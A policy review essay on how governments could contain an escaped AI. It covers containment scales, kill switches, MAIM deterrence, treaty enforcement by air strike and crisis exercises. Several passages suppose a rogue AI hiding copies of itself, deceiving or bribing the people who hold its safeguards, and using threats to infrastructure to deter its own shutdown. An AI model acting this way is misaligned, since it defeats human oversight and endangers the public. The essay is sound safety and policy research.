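Vermeer examined responses that are hard to justify in almost any emergency. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework covers a wider range and is intended to match each response to the severity of the incident. He starts with what an AI needs to operate on a large scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Authorities contain the AI by taking some of these away. The list runs roughly from least to most harmful to people, since shutting down data centres would generally do the least harm and shutting down power the most.

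| Class | How far the restrictions go | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than about one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, sending other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency orders from regulators, dividing up national networks |
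| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and factories | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

On this scale, turning off one data centre is Class 0, and shutting down large parts of the internet is Class 1. Gruetzemacher mentions an electromagnetic pulse as a possible way to cause a Class 2 shutdown if people could no longer turn systems off normally. He doubts that automatic cut-offs suit most Class 2 incidents, since a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

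His scale probably has fewer useful steps than the table suggests. He expects that an AI that has spread beyond one data centre would seldom be in just two or three, so the response might have to go straight from targeting one building to targeting a large part of a country's computing. For hostile systems, he considers both how capable the AI is and how deeply it is embedded in important infrastructure. The best time to respond is when a capable AI has just escaped and still depends on a few machines that people can identify. Once it had established itself elsewhere, a targeted response could fail, leaving only the damaging ones.

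Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use a class of containment when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out the chance that containment fails. Suppose a shutdown would kill 10,000 people and has a one in ten chance of preventing the AI's attack. It would save more lives than it took, on average, only if the attack would otherwise kill more than 100,000 people. Vermeer's doubts about whether the options would work are therefore a reason to set the threshold for using them much higher. A government would also have to allow for a false alarm, which this calculation does not include.

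### Containment without removal

Gruetzemacher's most useful point is that if authorities restore power and networks after a successful shutdown while a working copy of the AI remains, they merely reset "the clock to the pre-containment conditions". They would have gone through the disruption of a shutdown only to face the same AI again, which might have learned from its first attempt. He therefore separates containment from what he calls threat neutralisation, which means removing the danger before lifting the restrictions.

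After an accident, the fix could be as simple as disabling the mechanism that let several AI systems set one another off. Engineers could then restart the machines in a restricted "safe mode" while they checked them. But a hostile AI could hide copies of itself or deceive the people searching for it. Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunter AI at this stage instead of at the start, because hunting down copies is slower than cutting off the things they depend on. By then, however, the hunter could not easily travel across networks that the authorities had shut down, so they might have to reconnect small groups of machines and clean one group at a time.

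The surest method he describes is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and network equipment. He doubts that governments would do this unless the AI had already caused near-existential damage. That seems right, because each day offline would visibly harm people, while a hidden copy of the AI might give no sign that it existed. Political pressure to reconnect would therefore grow even if the danger had not changed.

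Gruetzemacher does not explain how authorities would verify that the threat was gone, which he acknowledges is a serious gap. Inspectors can show that a particular server holds no copy of the AI, but they can't search every disk in the world for a file that someone may have encrypted or renamed. A government would probably have to settle for evidence that any remaining copies lacked the hardware to do much harm.

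Removing the AI would not necessarily end the emergency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other people and systems may already have acted on its output. If an AI had given false instructions to a chemical plant or sent malicious software to thousands of companies, deleting the model would not correct the instructions or remove the software. Responders would have to find and fix these problems separately.

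### Preparing to survive a shutdown

One of the two ways Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare is by making it physically harder for an AI to escape human control. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled equipment. Power plants could have manual shutdown controls that no software could override, and restarting a plant could require two people on site.

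Gruetzemacher bases this partly on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which argues that even a superintelligent system would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. An AI can't guess a sufficiently long random key by intelligence alone, and it can't move a mechanical switch without something to move it. This is a good answer to the claim that a very capable AI could do anything. But people would hold the keys and operate the switches, and an AI might deceive or bribe them. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI could still get past the safeguards by persuading people, but he aims to force it to rely on methods that might fail.

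The other kind of preparation is to make a shutdown less deadly. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicine and electricity, and suggests planning for nationwide disruption, whereas most disaster plans cover a smaller area. If leaders knew people could get through a week without networks, they would be more willing to order a shutdown while it could still work. He says that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings.

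Easier shutdowns could also tempt leaders to use them too soon or for other purposes, such as silencing protesters, as Egypt did. That risk is a good reason for strict rules about who can order a shutdown, but only a weak reason not to store food and medicine or teach waterworks staff to run pumps by hand. These preparations would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, and they depend less on guesses about what a future AI could do than anything else Vermeer and Gruetzemacher discuss.

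Shutting down AI systems may become more disruptive as infrastructure comes to depend on them. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is quickly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If a utility came to need AI to balance its grid, shutting down a data centre to stop a rogue system might also disable the AI that the utility relied on to supply power. Utilities could limit the disruption by keeping manual procedures and practising them, but it would grow with each year that they did not.

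### How much these judgements can tell us

Vermeer asked what would have to be true for each option to work and then judged whether that was likely. Gruetzemacher sorted possible incidents into categories and matched responses to them. Neither ran an experiment. Their methods are good at exposing hidden requirements, such as the need for foreign companies to help with an internet shutdown. Neither author gives probabilities, which are hard to estimate this way.

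The two papers also do not independently confirm each other. Gruetzemacher was one of the two peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper, and his framework builds on Vermeer's work. Some of his categories are unsettled. He puts AI sent against a rogue AI in Class 0 in his table but in Class 1 in a footnote, and he says the boundaries are grey. He also leaves out detection and most of the problem of getting countries to cooperate, which could determine whether any of his measures worked.

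Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably would not stop an AI that had spread worldwide, that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is extremely important. His strongest argument is against the pulse, which any one of several separate problems would defeat. His argument against relying on a sudden, unilateral internet shutdown is nearly as strong. But he deliberately excluded local action, so his paper does not show that a rogue AI would be unstoppable. Many governments turning off known sites at the same time might work better than anything the United States could do alone, and he suggests planning for such coordinated responses.

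Some of the remaining questions can be tested cheaply and safely. A data centre operator could time how long it takes to shut down every server, including the ones on backup power. A cloud company could hide a harmless program on its machines and see whether its staff could find every copy. A utility could disconnect its offices from the internet for a day and count what stopped working. Drills on real equipment are needed to show whether anyone could carry out officials' orders in time, because a crisis exercise like the one Smith and colleagues ran can show only what officials would choose to do.

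## Deterrence theory applied to AI

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher considered what to do once an AI has escaped. Other writers want governments to threaten an attack much earlier, to discourage a rival from building such a system at all. They take the idea from the Cold War, but their proposal is closer to Israel's bombing of Osirak than to keeping nuclear missiles in reserve.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

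Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known proposal for applying deterrence to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country with sole control of a superintelligent system could overpower every other country, and that a country that lost control of one would endanger everyone. They expect that rivals, threatened either way, would sabotage the project before it was finished, and that governments that foresaw this would not try for dominance. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

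The proposal is partly a forecast of what states will do and partly advice on what they should do. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, complain that the paper blurs the two. They mostly dispute the forecast. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to them and several other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

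The main trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and his colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human involvement. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, or lose control of the result.

A worried rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage it secretly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training, or attack the data centre's computers or power supply more openly. If that failed, it could bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds assassinating researchers, using small nuclear weapons on AI sites and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse over the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

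Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep this from turning into a war. Governments would explain in advance which steps they might take, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of an invasion. They would build large data centres far from cities. They would keep advanced chips away from extremists, because threats work only on people who weigh the consequences. Inspectors, perhaps with help from AI, would check what each data centre was doing. Governments would also leave their projects vulnerable enough for a rival to sabotage, which a country that considers AI essential to its security would probably be reluctant to do.

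### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements have little in common.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before its rival completes a dangerous AI |
| What makes it act | Missiles in flight | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
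| How it finds out | Radar and satellites | Spies, or inspectors if the rival allows them |
| What its action does | Destroys the attacker's cities, almost certainly | Delays the project, perhaps for a short time |
| What happens if both sides wait | Nobody attacks | One side may gain a decisive lead |

The last row matters most in a crisis. A Cold War leader unsure whether an attack was coming could wait, because the submarines would survive it. Under MAIM, waiting could mean losing the chance to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

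Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They call their approach pre-emption, not retaliation, and say that critics should not judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which survived even though its assumptions were often strained. They also intend it to work for only some years, until states can agree on something more stable. This defence is reasonable, but it loses most of the support that the nuclear record seemed to offer. They compare their approach with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that example is weak support for pre-emption while Iran's enriched uranium is still missing.

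### When sabotage would be worth it

We can write down roughly when a state would gain from carrying out its threat. It gains if

**chance of success × expected loss avoided > direct cost + (chance of escalation × cost of escalation)**

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 points if a rival came to dominate it, and thinks the rival's project has a 50% chance of leading to this. Its expected loss is 500 points. If it launches a cyberattack, it loses 20 points and has a 10% chance of starting a war in which it would lose another 1,000, so its expected loss from attacking is 120 points.

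| Situation | Chance of success | Expected loss avoided | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on one known site | 60% | 500 | 300 | 120 | Yes |
| Same, but the state sees only a 15% chance of danger | 60% | 150 | 90 | 120 | No |
| Same as the first, but copies exist elsewhere | 10% | 500 | 50 | 120 | No |
| Air strike costing 50, with a 50% chance of war | 80% | 500 | 400 | 550 | No |
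| Copies exist elsewhere, but the host country agrees to the attack | 10% | 500 | 50 | 20 | Yes |

If 500 points are at stake and attacking loses 120, the attack must have at least a 24% chance of success to be worthwhile. Copying the AI's software can lower the chance of success below 24% without making the AI less dangerous. The air strike is more likely to succeed than the cyberattack, but the risk of war makes it a worse choice.

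Poor intelligence can lead a state to make mistakes in both directions. If the true chance of danger is 50% and its spies report 15%, the state holds back when it should act. If they overestimate the danger, it attacks a project it should have left alone.

The calculation also depends on how long the damage lasts. If the rival rebuilds within six months and the delay lowers the danger by only a tenth, the loss avoided is 50 instead of 500, and the expected benefit of the first cyberattack falls from 300 to 30. But a leader who believes that the country's survival is at stake might put the loss at 10,000 points instead of 1,000, which would make every attack in the table look worthwhile. Nobody knows the real numbers, and much of the argument over MAIM is about which estimates are plausible.

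### Whether states could carry out the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. According to Mazarr, one of their main objections is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states do not need to. The leading projects depend on enormous data centres that give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

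The two sides are picturing different attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a determined state could disrupt one leading project. The RAND objection is stronger if the project can move to other data centres, which is more likely once its owner expects an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. He expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it.

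A state might also be too afraid of retaliation to attack a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also currently regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such attitudes change when the strategic facts do, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but attitudes to nuclear weapons changed only after the destruction of two cities and a long arms race, whereas a government might have to decide about an AI project within months.

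### Where to draw the line

The critics agree most about the lack of a red line, a clear point at which a state would attack. AI companies already use AI in their research, and its share of the work can rise gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because no single increase seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Even developers can't predict very well what their next model will be able to do.

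Foreign governments would know less than the developers. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that countries would struggle to follow one another's progress reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs the inspections to know that the line has been crossed.

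Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, because most forecasts suggest that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that the recursion would take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without defining "devastating", and nobody has taken down the US power grid. A government could also use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

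Deterrence can work without a precise threshold. For example, an undefined threat of nuclear retaliation may keep China from attacking the American power grid. But this example is not much like an AI project. Everyone would notice if the grid collapsed, even if it was unclear beforehand how bad an attack would have to be to provoke retaliation, whereas an AI could begin recursively improving itself inside a data centre that looked the same from outside as it had the week before. The example also supports critics who doubt that countries can deter AI projects by threatening to attack data centres, because the same nuclear threat that protects American power stations may also protect American data centres from China.

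Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a leading model. Outsiders could see a violation more easily, and there would be more time to act. But governments would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

### Whether the threat would change anyone's mind

Even if sabotage were easy, it might not deter. The RAND critics observed that a country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or refuses and is attacked. It may as well continue and hope to avoid or survive an attack. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that superintelligence would be worth 1,000 points to a country with a 50% chance of building it. If sabotage would stop the project 60% of the time, the chance falls to 20%, and the attempt is still worth 200 points. The country would continue if the project used resources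 worth less than that, and its rival would still gain from sabotaging it. Abecassis says that roughly this happened in policy games he took part in, where the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both kept building.

To persuade a country to give up its AI project, its rival would have to threaten something the country values more. Abecassis distinguishes between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Specialists often consider denial safer. If sabotage can't deny a country superintelligence, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which raises the risk of a wider war.

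Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A country that feared sabotage might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, or spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on research. If it ignored several warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits are plausible but much smaller than the peace MAIM's name suggests. The last one is also doubtful, because a country that strengthened its defences out of fear could look aggressive to everyone else.

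*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a more mathematical objection. In its model of nuclear deterrence, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by attacking if the other holds back. The essay then models a race in which the winner's payoff from superintelligence could be infinite. In that race, each side does better by building superintelligence now, whatever the other does, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

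This argument depends almost entirely on the prize being infinite. A prize of infinite value is worth any risk, so no threat, even of nuclear war, could deter anyone from pursuing it. With a large but finite prize, whether a threat deters depends on the odds, as in the sum above. The essay argues more convincingly, though less formally, that a leader who imagines endless wealth and safety on the other side of the race may take risks that would have seemed mad during the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja did not answer this essay.

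Delaney tried to quantify the forecast. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thought there was a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen, and raising each guess to 80% would double that. He also assumes that a few nuclear pulses could set American AI back by years, which Vermeer's analysis gives reason to doubt.

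The most serious worry is that MAIM would make war more likely. Each government would study the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough and prepare to attack on ambiguous evidence. The RAND critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies to the race to superintelligence, which would tempt rivals to attack one another with or without their proposal. They are partly right, because the fear would exist anyway and talking about red lines beforehand could prevent some mistakes. But their proposal asks states to keep attacks ready and leave their data centres exposed, which would make a mistaken attack easier to carry out. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would have countries such as France and Britain announce their own thresholds. Having more countries watching would improve the chances of noticing a dangerous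 project, but it would also increase the risk that one of them attacks a harmless project.

### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed a different way to avoid a war over AI. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. It was inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Like a second-strike force, an AI industry that could survive an attack would leave a rival with little to gain by attacking it.

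Mazarr's own alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and try to stay roughly level. Most of the effort would go into protecting society from AI-related harm, including attacks on infrastructure. He thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so neither country will face a single moment when it must strike or be dominated.

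The main disagreement is over whether AI progress will be gradual. If it is, as Mazarr expects, preventive attacks would be dangerous and unnecessary. If recursive AI improvement multiplied a country's lead within a few months, resilience might not be enough, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. Mazarr accepts that a sudden threshold could change the calculation, but thinks leaders on both sides will see that progress is gradual. Neither forecast can be proved, but resilience is useful under both, because a water system that can withstand an enemy's AI can probably withstand a criminal's too.

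The two strategies give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them visible and vulnerable, while Mazarr wants them hidden, dispersed and hardened. Weak security would make it easier for a rogue AI to escape or for a thief to steal its weights, and hiding and dispersing the computing would make the AI harder to switch off. A government could avoid some of these problems by hardening its data centres against outsiders while keeping a list of their locations and a manual way to turn them off.

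### Enforcing a treaty by air strike

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed using force to stop all countries from building superintelligence, rather than to preserve a balance between AI powers. He thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it. In a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an international ban on large training runs and for governments to track every advanced chip. He argued that members of the agreement should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it built a forbidden cluster of chips. He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed members should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

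Yudkowsky has said that he meant conventional attacks on data centres, not nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, as some readers thought. He wanted the members to attack even if the country that owned the data centres had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He also wanted them to state this openly, because a country that expected them to back down might start a war by mistake. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the proposal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They proposed that governments first explain their fear and ask the country to stop, then use sabotage or air strikes if it refused.

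One article of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues authorises "Protective Actions" to stop a country from developing superintelligence. Members may use them only as a last resort, must explain their protective purpose and must end them promptly when certain conditions are met. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes penalties ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

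This plan avoids some of MAIM's problems. Large clusters of chips are easier to see than a recursion, and a ban that applies to everyone is less likely to look like one country's attempt to hold another back. But Scher admits that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work would be difficult. The threat would be most believable against a small country outside the treaty. If the United States or China left, carrying out the threat would risk nuclear war, the same danger that makes MAIM's threat hard to believe.

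Whether that danger is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely the data centre is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, again for illustration, that a strike has a 50% chance of preventing human extinction if the data centre would otherwise cause it, and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people. The risk of war then amounts to 100 million deaths on average. With about eight billion people alive, the strike saves more lives than it takes, on average, if the data centre has more than a 2.5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is far higher, and on that assumption his conclusion follows. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should find the proposal appalling. Governments would have to agree on this chance, or at least on whether it was above the threshold, before they could act together. The calculation also covers only one strike, and a determined country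 might build again.

Scher and colleagues cite the efforts to stop Iran and Iraq from building nuclear weapons as precedents. Iraq in the 1990s is the better precedent, but it had just lost a war and had to let inspectors in. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so neither case shows what would happen if the members struck a country that has them.

### Deterring the AI itself

All these threats are aimed at people, but they could still reduce the risk of a rogue AI by giving governments and companies a reason to avoid methods that might lead to one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country starting a recursion would alarm even its allies, who would also be in danger if it lost control. Once a system had escaped, though, the same threats could do harm. A government that expected its rivals to bomb its data centres would have a strong reason to hide the escape from them when it most needed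 their help. The Soviet Union similarly hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a country would punish if a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacked it. One answer is the agents themselves. Under Abecassis's conditions, a threat deters only if the threatened party knows where the line is, believes the threat, stands to lose more than it would gain, and considers the consequences when it decides what to do. Automated systems that set one another off by accident would fail the last condition, because none of them is deciding whether to attack. An AI that plans ahead might meet it, even if it did not fear death as a person does. If it were trying to achieve something, deletion would stop it from succeeding, and it could take that into account.

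The threat would have to come with a promise, though. A state that threatens to bomb a data centre unless work stops is also promising not to bomb it if work stops. People dealing with a rogue AI would probably want to delete it whether it obeyed or not. An AI that understood this would gain nothing by giving itself up and would do better to hide. It might even attack with a poor chance of success, because it would have no chance if it surrendered.

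Responders could offer to keep a copy of the AI in storage, or to let it run on isolated machines. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay that treats people and AI systems as players in a game, suggests that economic and technological ties might make cooperation rational even for an AI with harmful goals. An AI that had just attacked a power grid would have few such ties. No court would enforce the responders' promise to it, and people could not confirm that it had shut down every copy of itself. Each side would have to take a risk before it could trust the other, much as in 1946, and the AI might think thousands of times faster than the people dealing with it.

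Denial, through the strong defences Gruetzemacher suggests, is more promising because it doesn't require trust. It would work less well on an AI that misjudged the defences or expected its developer to replace it soon. An AI that held back might also use the time to gather resources and attack when its chances had improved.

A rogue AI might also deter people from shutting it down. If it controlled part of a country's power or water supply, it could threaten to wreck the equipment in response. Unlike Cold War leaders, it might have no cities of its own to protect, and copies abroad could carry out the threat after the original was shut down. Officials would have to decide whether it was bluffing, and they would be in a much better position if staff could run the waterworks by hand.

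## Crisis exercises and survey experiments

Arguments about deterrence depend on guesses about how leaders would react to a threat. Researchers can check some of those guesses by giving officials an invented crisis and recording what they recommend, or by asking members of the public how their government should respond to one. Neither method closely reproduces a real emergency, but both produce evidence about people's choices, which tests of relays and transformers cannot provide.

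### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The closest test so far is Robot Insurgency, a game that RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

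Fifty people took part, according to the report's table. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the level of principals. The others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied between runs, with officials making up all eleven players in the fourth but only one of the twelve in the third.

At the start of the game, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

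In the first turn, what the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured | How they would treat China |
|---|---|---|
| China | A forceful response to an act of war, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan | As the enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | As a member of the coalition, if possible |
| A rogue AI | Locking down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | As a partner whose help is urgently needed |

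The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so they would have to choose. A wrong guess would also be hard to undo, because Chinese leaders might well take a sudden request for help as a trick if American forces had spent the first week preparing for war.

All four groups wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Players said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. This is worrying because in the first hours officials would probably know neither what was coming next nor who had attacked, so they would want to act when they had reason to wait.

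Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame:

- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These choices are sensible and much milder than most responses that people borrow from nuclear history. Of these, only isolating a data centre would directly interrupt an AI system.

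All four groups also wanted to shut down the machines that were infected or at risk, and all four doubted that the government could do it. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Its entries are as broad as energy and health care, so officials could not use it to decide which pumps to disconnect first. The government would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of which are foreign. Some players wanted physical off switches built into the machines, because an attacker that controlled a machine's software could ignore an order to stop.

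### What the players said about extreme force

In the second turn every group wanted to attack the AI, but the players were unsure how. They brainstormed options ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues do not say how many players took pulse weapons seriously, whether they meant a nuclear explosion, or whether any group recommended the idea to the president. The exercise is therefore good evidence that experienced people would think of using a pulse weapon within two hours, but not that they would order its use. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, published his sceptical assessment of such options a month later.

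Many players thought that by the second turn it might be almost impossible to respond effectively, because the agents had spread so far. They put more hope in preparations made before the crisis. All the groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. Players in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would also need a separate way to talk to companies and allies. The channel to China would be vulnerable too if it ran over the same networks.

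In each run, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for defence. A general shutdown could remove that defence, but to rely on it, the government would have to trust that its own AI was not part of the problem.

Two of the groups discussed what the public might do. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment that responders needed. Neither group settled the question.

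### How much weight the exercise can bear

RAND's notetakers recorded the discussions, and its analysts then picked out the issues that seemed to affect decisions most. The players did not vote, so we can't say what share of them favoured any option. The findings that came up in all four runs deserve the most weight, because the groups had such different members. They include the demand for targeted shutdowns and the doubt about carrying them out. The argument about compromised telephones is persuasive, but only one group made it.

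The design may also have made a rogue AI easier to believe in than it would be in a real crisis. The researchers built the scenario around loss of control, invited many people because of their interest in AI, and told the players in the second turn who was responsible. A real president would get an assessment with a stated level of confidence, and some advisers would dispute it. Even OpenAI took four days after the Hugging Face break-in became public to trace it to its own models. A government investigating machines it did not own could take much longer than the game's one week.

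Nobody played China either, so although the players agreed that they would need Chinese cooperation, the game could not show whether China would cooperate or what it would ask for in return. The American plan of 1946 seemed reasonable to most of the people who wrote it, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

A larger game can compare groups of players. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a game with 580 players to study how new technology and uncertainty about it affect decisions in a nuclear crisis. RAND could do something similar by telling some groups that an AI was responsible and leaving others unsure. It plans further runs in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure.

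### Other AI crisis games

The three European exercises that Shamir and colleagues reported in July 2026 used the same two-turn format, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing the cabinet in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded and publicly supported the company that made it. In the second turn, another developer openly released an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressuring the first company would no longer solve the problem.

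The players in the European game knew much more about the attackers than the American players did, but they had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. They spent time debating this when they could have been responding, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. The American players knew of 26 deaths from the beginning and did not face this problem in the same way. The players in the European game were also reluctant to act against a company their government had promoted, since that meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. An AI emergency that began with a slow increase in hacking might resemble the European game more than the American one, and governments might lose their best chance to contain it while they were still debating whether it was a crisis.

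RAND also used the format for a biological scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about an AI-generated virus, run ten times with 119 participants. The capabilities identified through the game included better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence. As in Robot Insurgency, players wanted to find out sooner what was happening.

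*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated what governments can do against many scenarios at once, to try to avoid a wish list that simply reflected the plot of one game. It was a desk study with no players. It covered four kinds of threat: loss of control, a grab for power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each, the researchers chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, for instance in whether anyone had intended the harm. They then judged whether each government capability could be used in time, whether it would help, what damage it might do and whether anything could replace it.

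Existing institutions could partly cope with the biological and cyber scenarios but did much worse on loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitutes. If a government had a 90% chance of getting each of the 12 right, and the chances were independent, it would get them all right only 28% of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues also found that coordination helps in most scenarios but seldom ends the crisis. Mobilising government institutions ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried. When they counted only capabilities that could stop the crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. This supports the American players' interest in targeted shutdowns. The numbers are uncertain because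 the team covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, with no more than two people rating each one, and the researchers say they consider the ranking tentative.

Most other exercises have left less evidence. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. It recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but describes its findings as preliminary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in which participants had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control, which is probably more realistic than being told what had happened.

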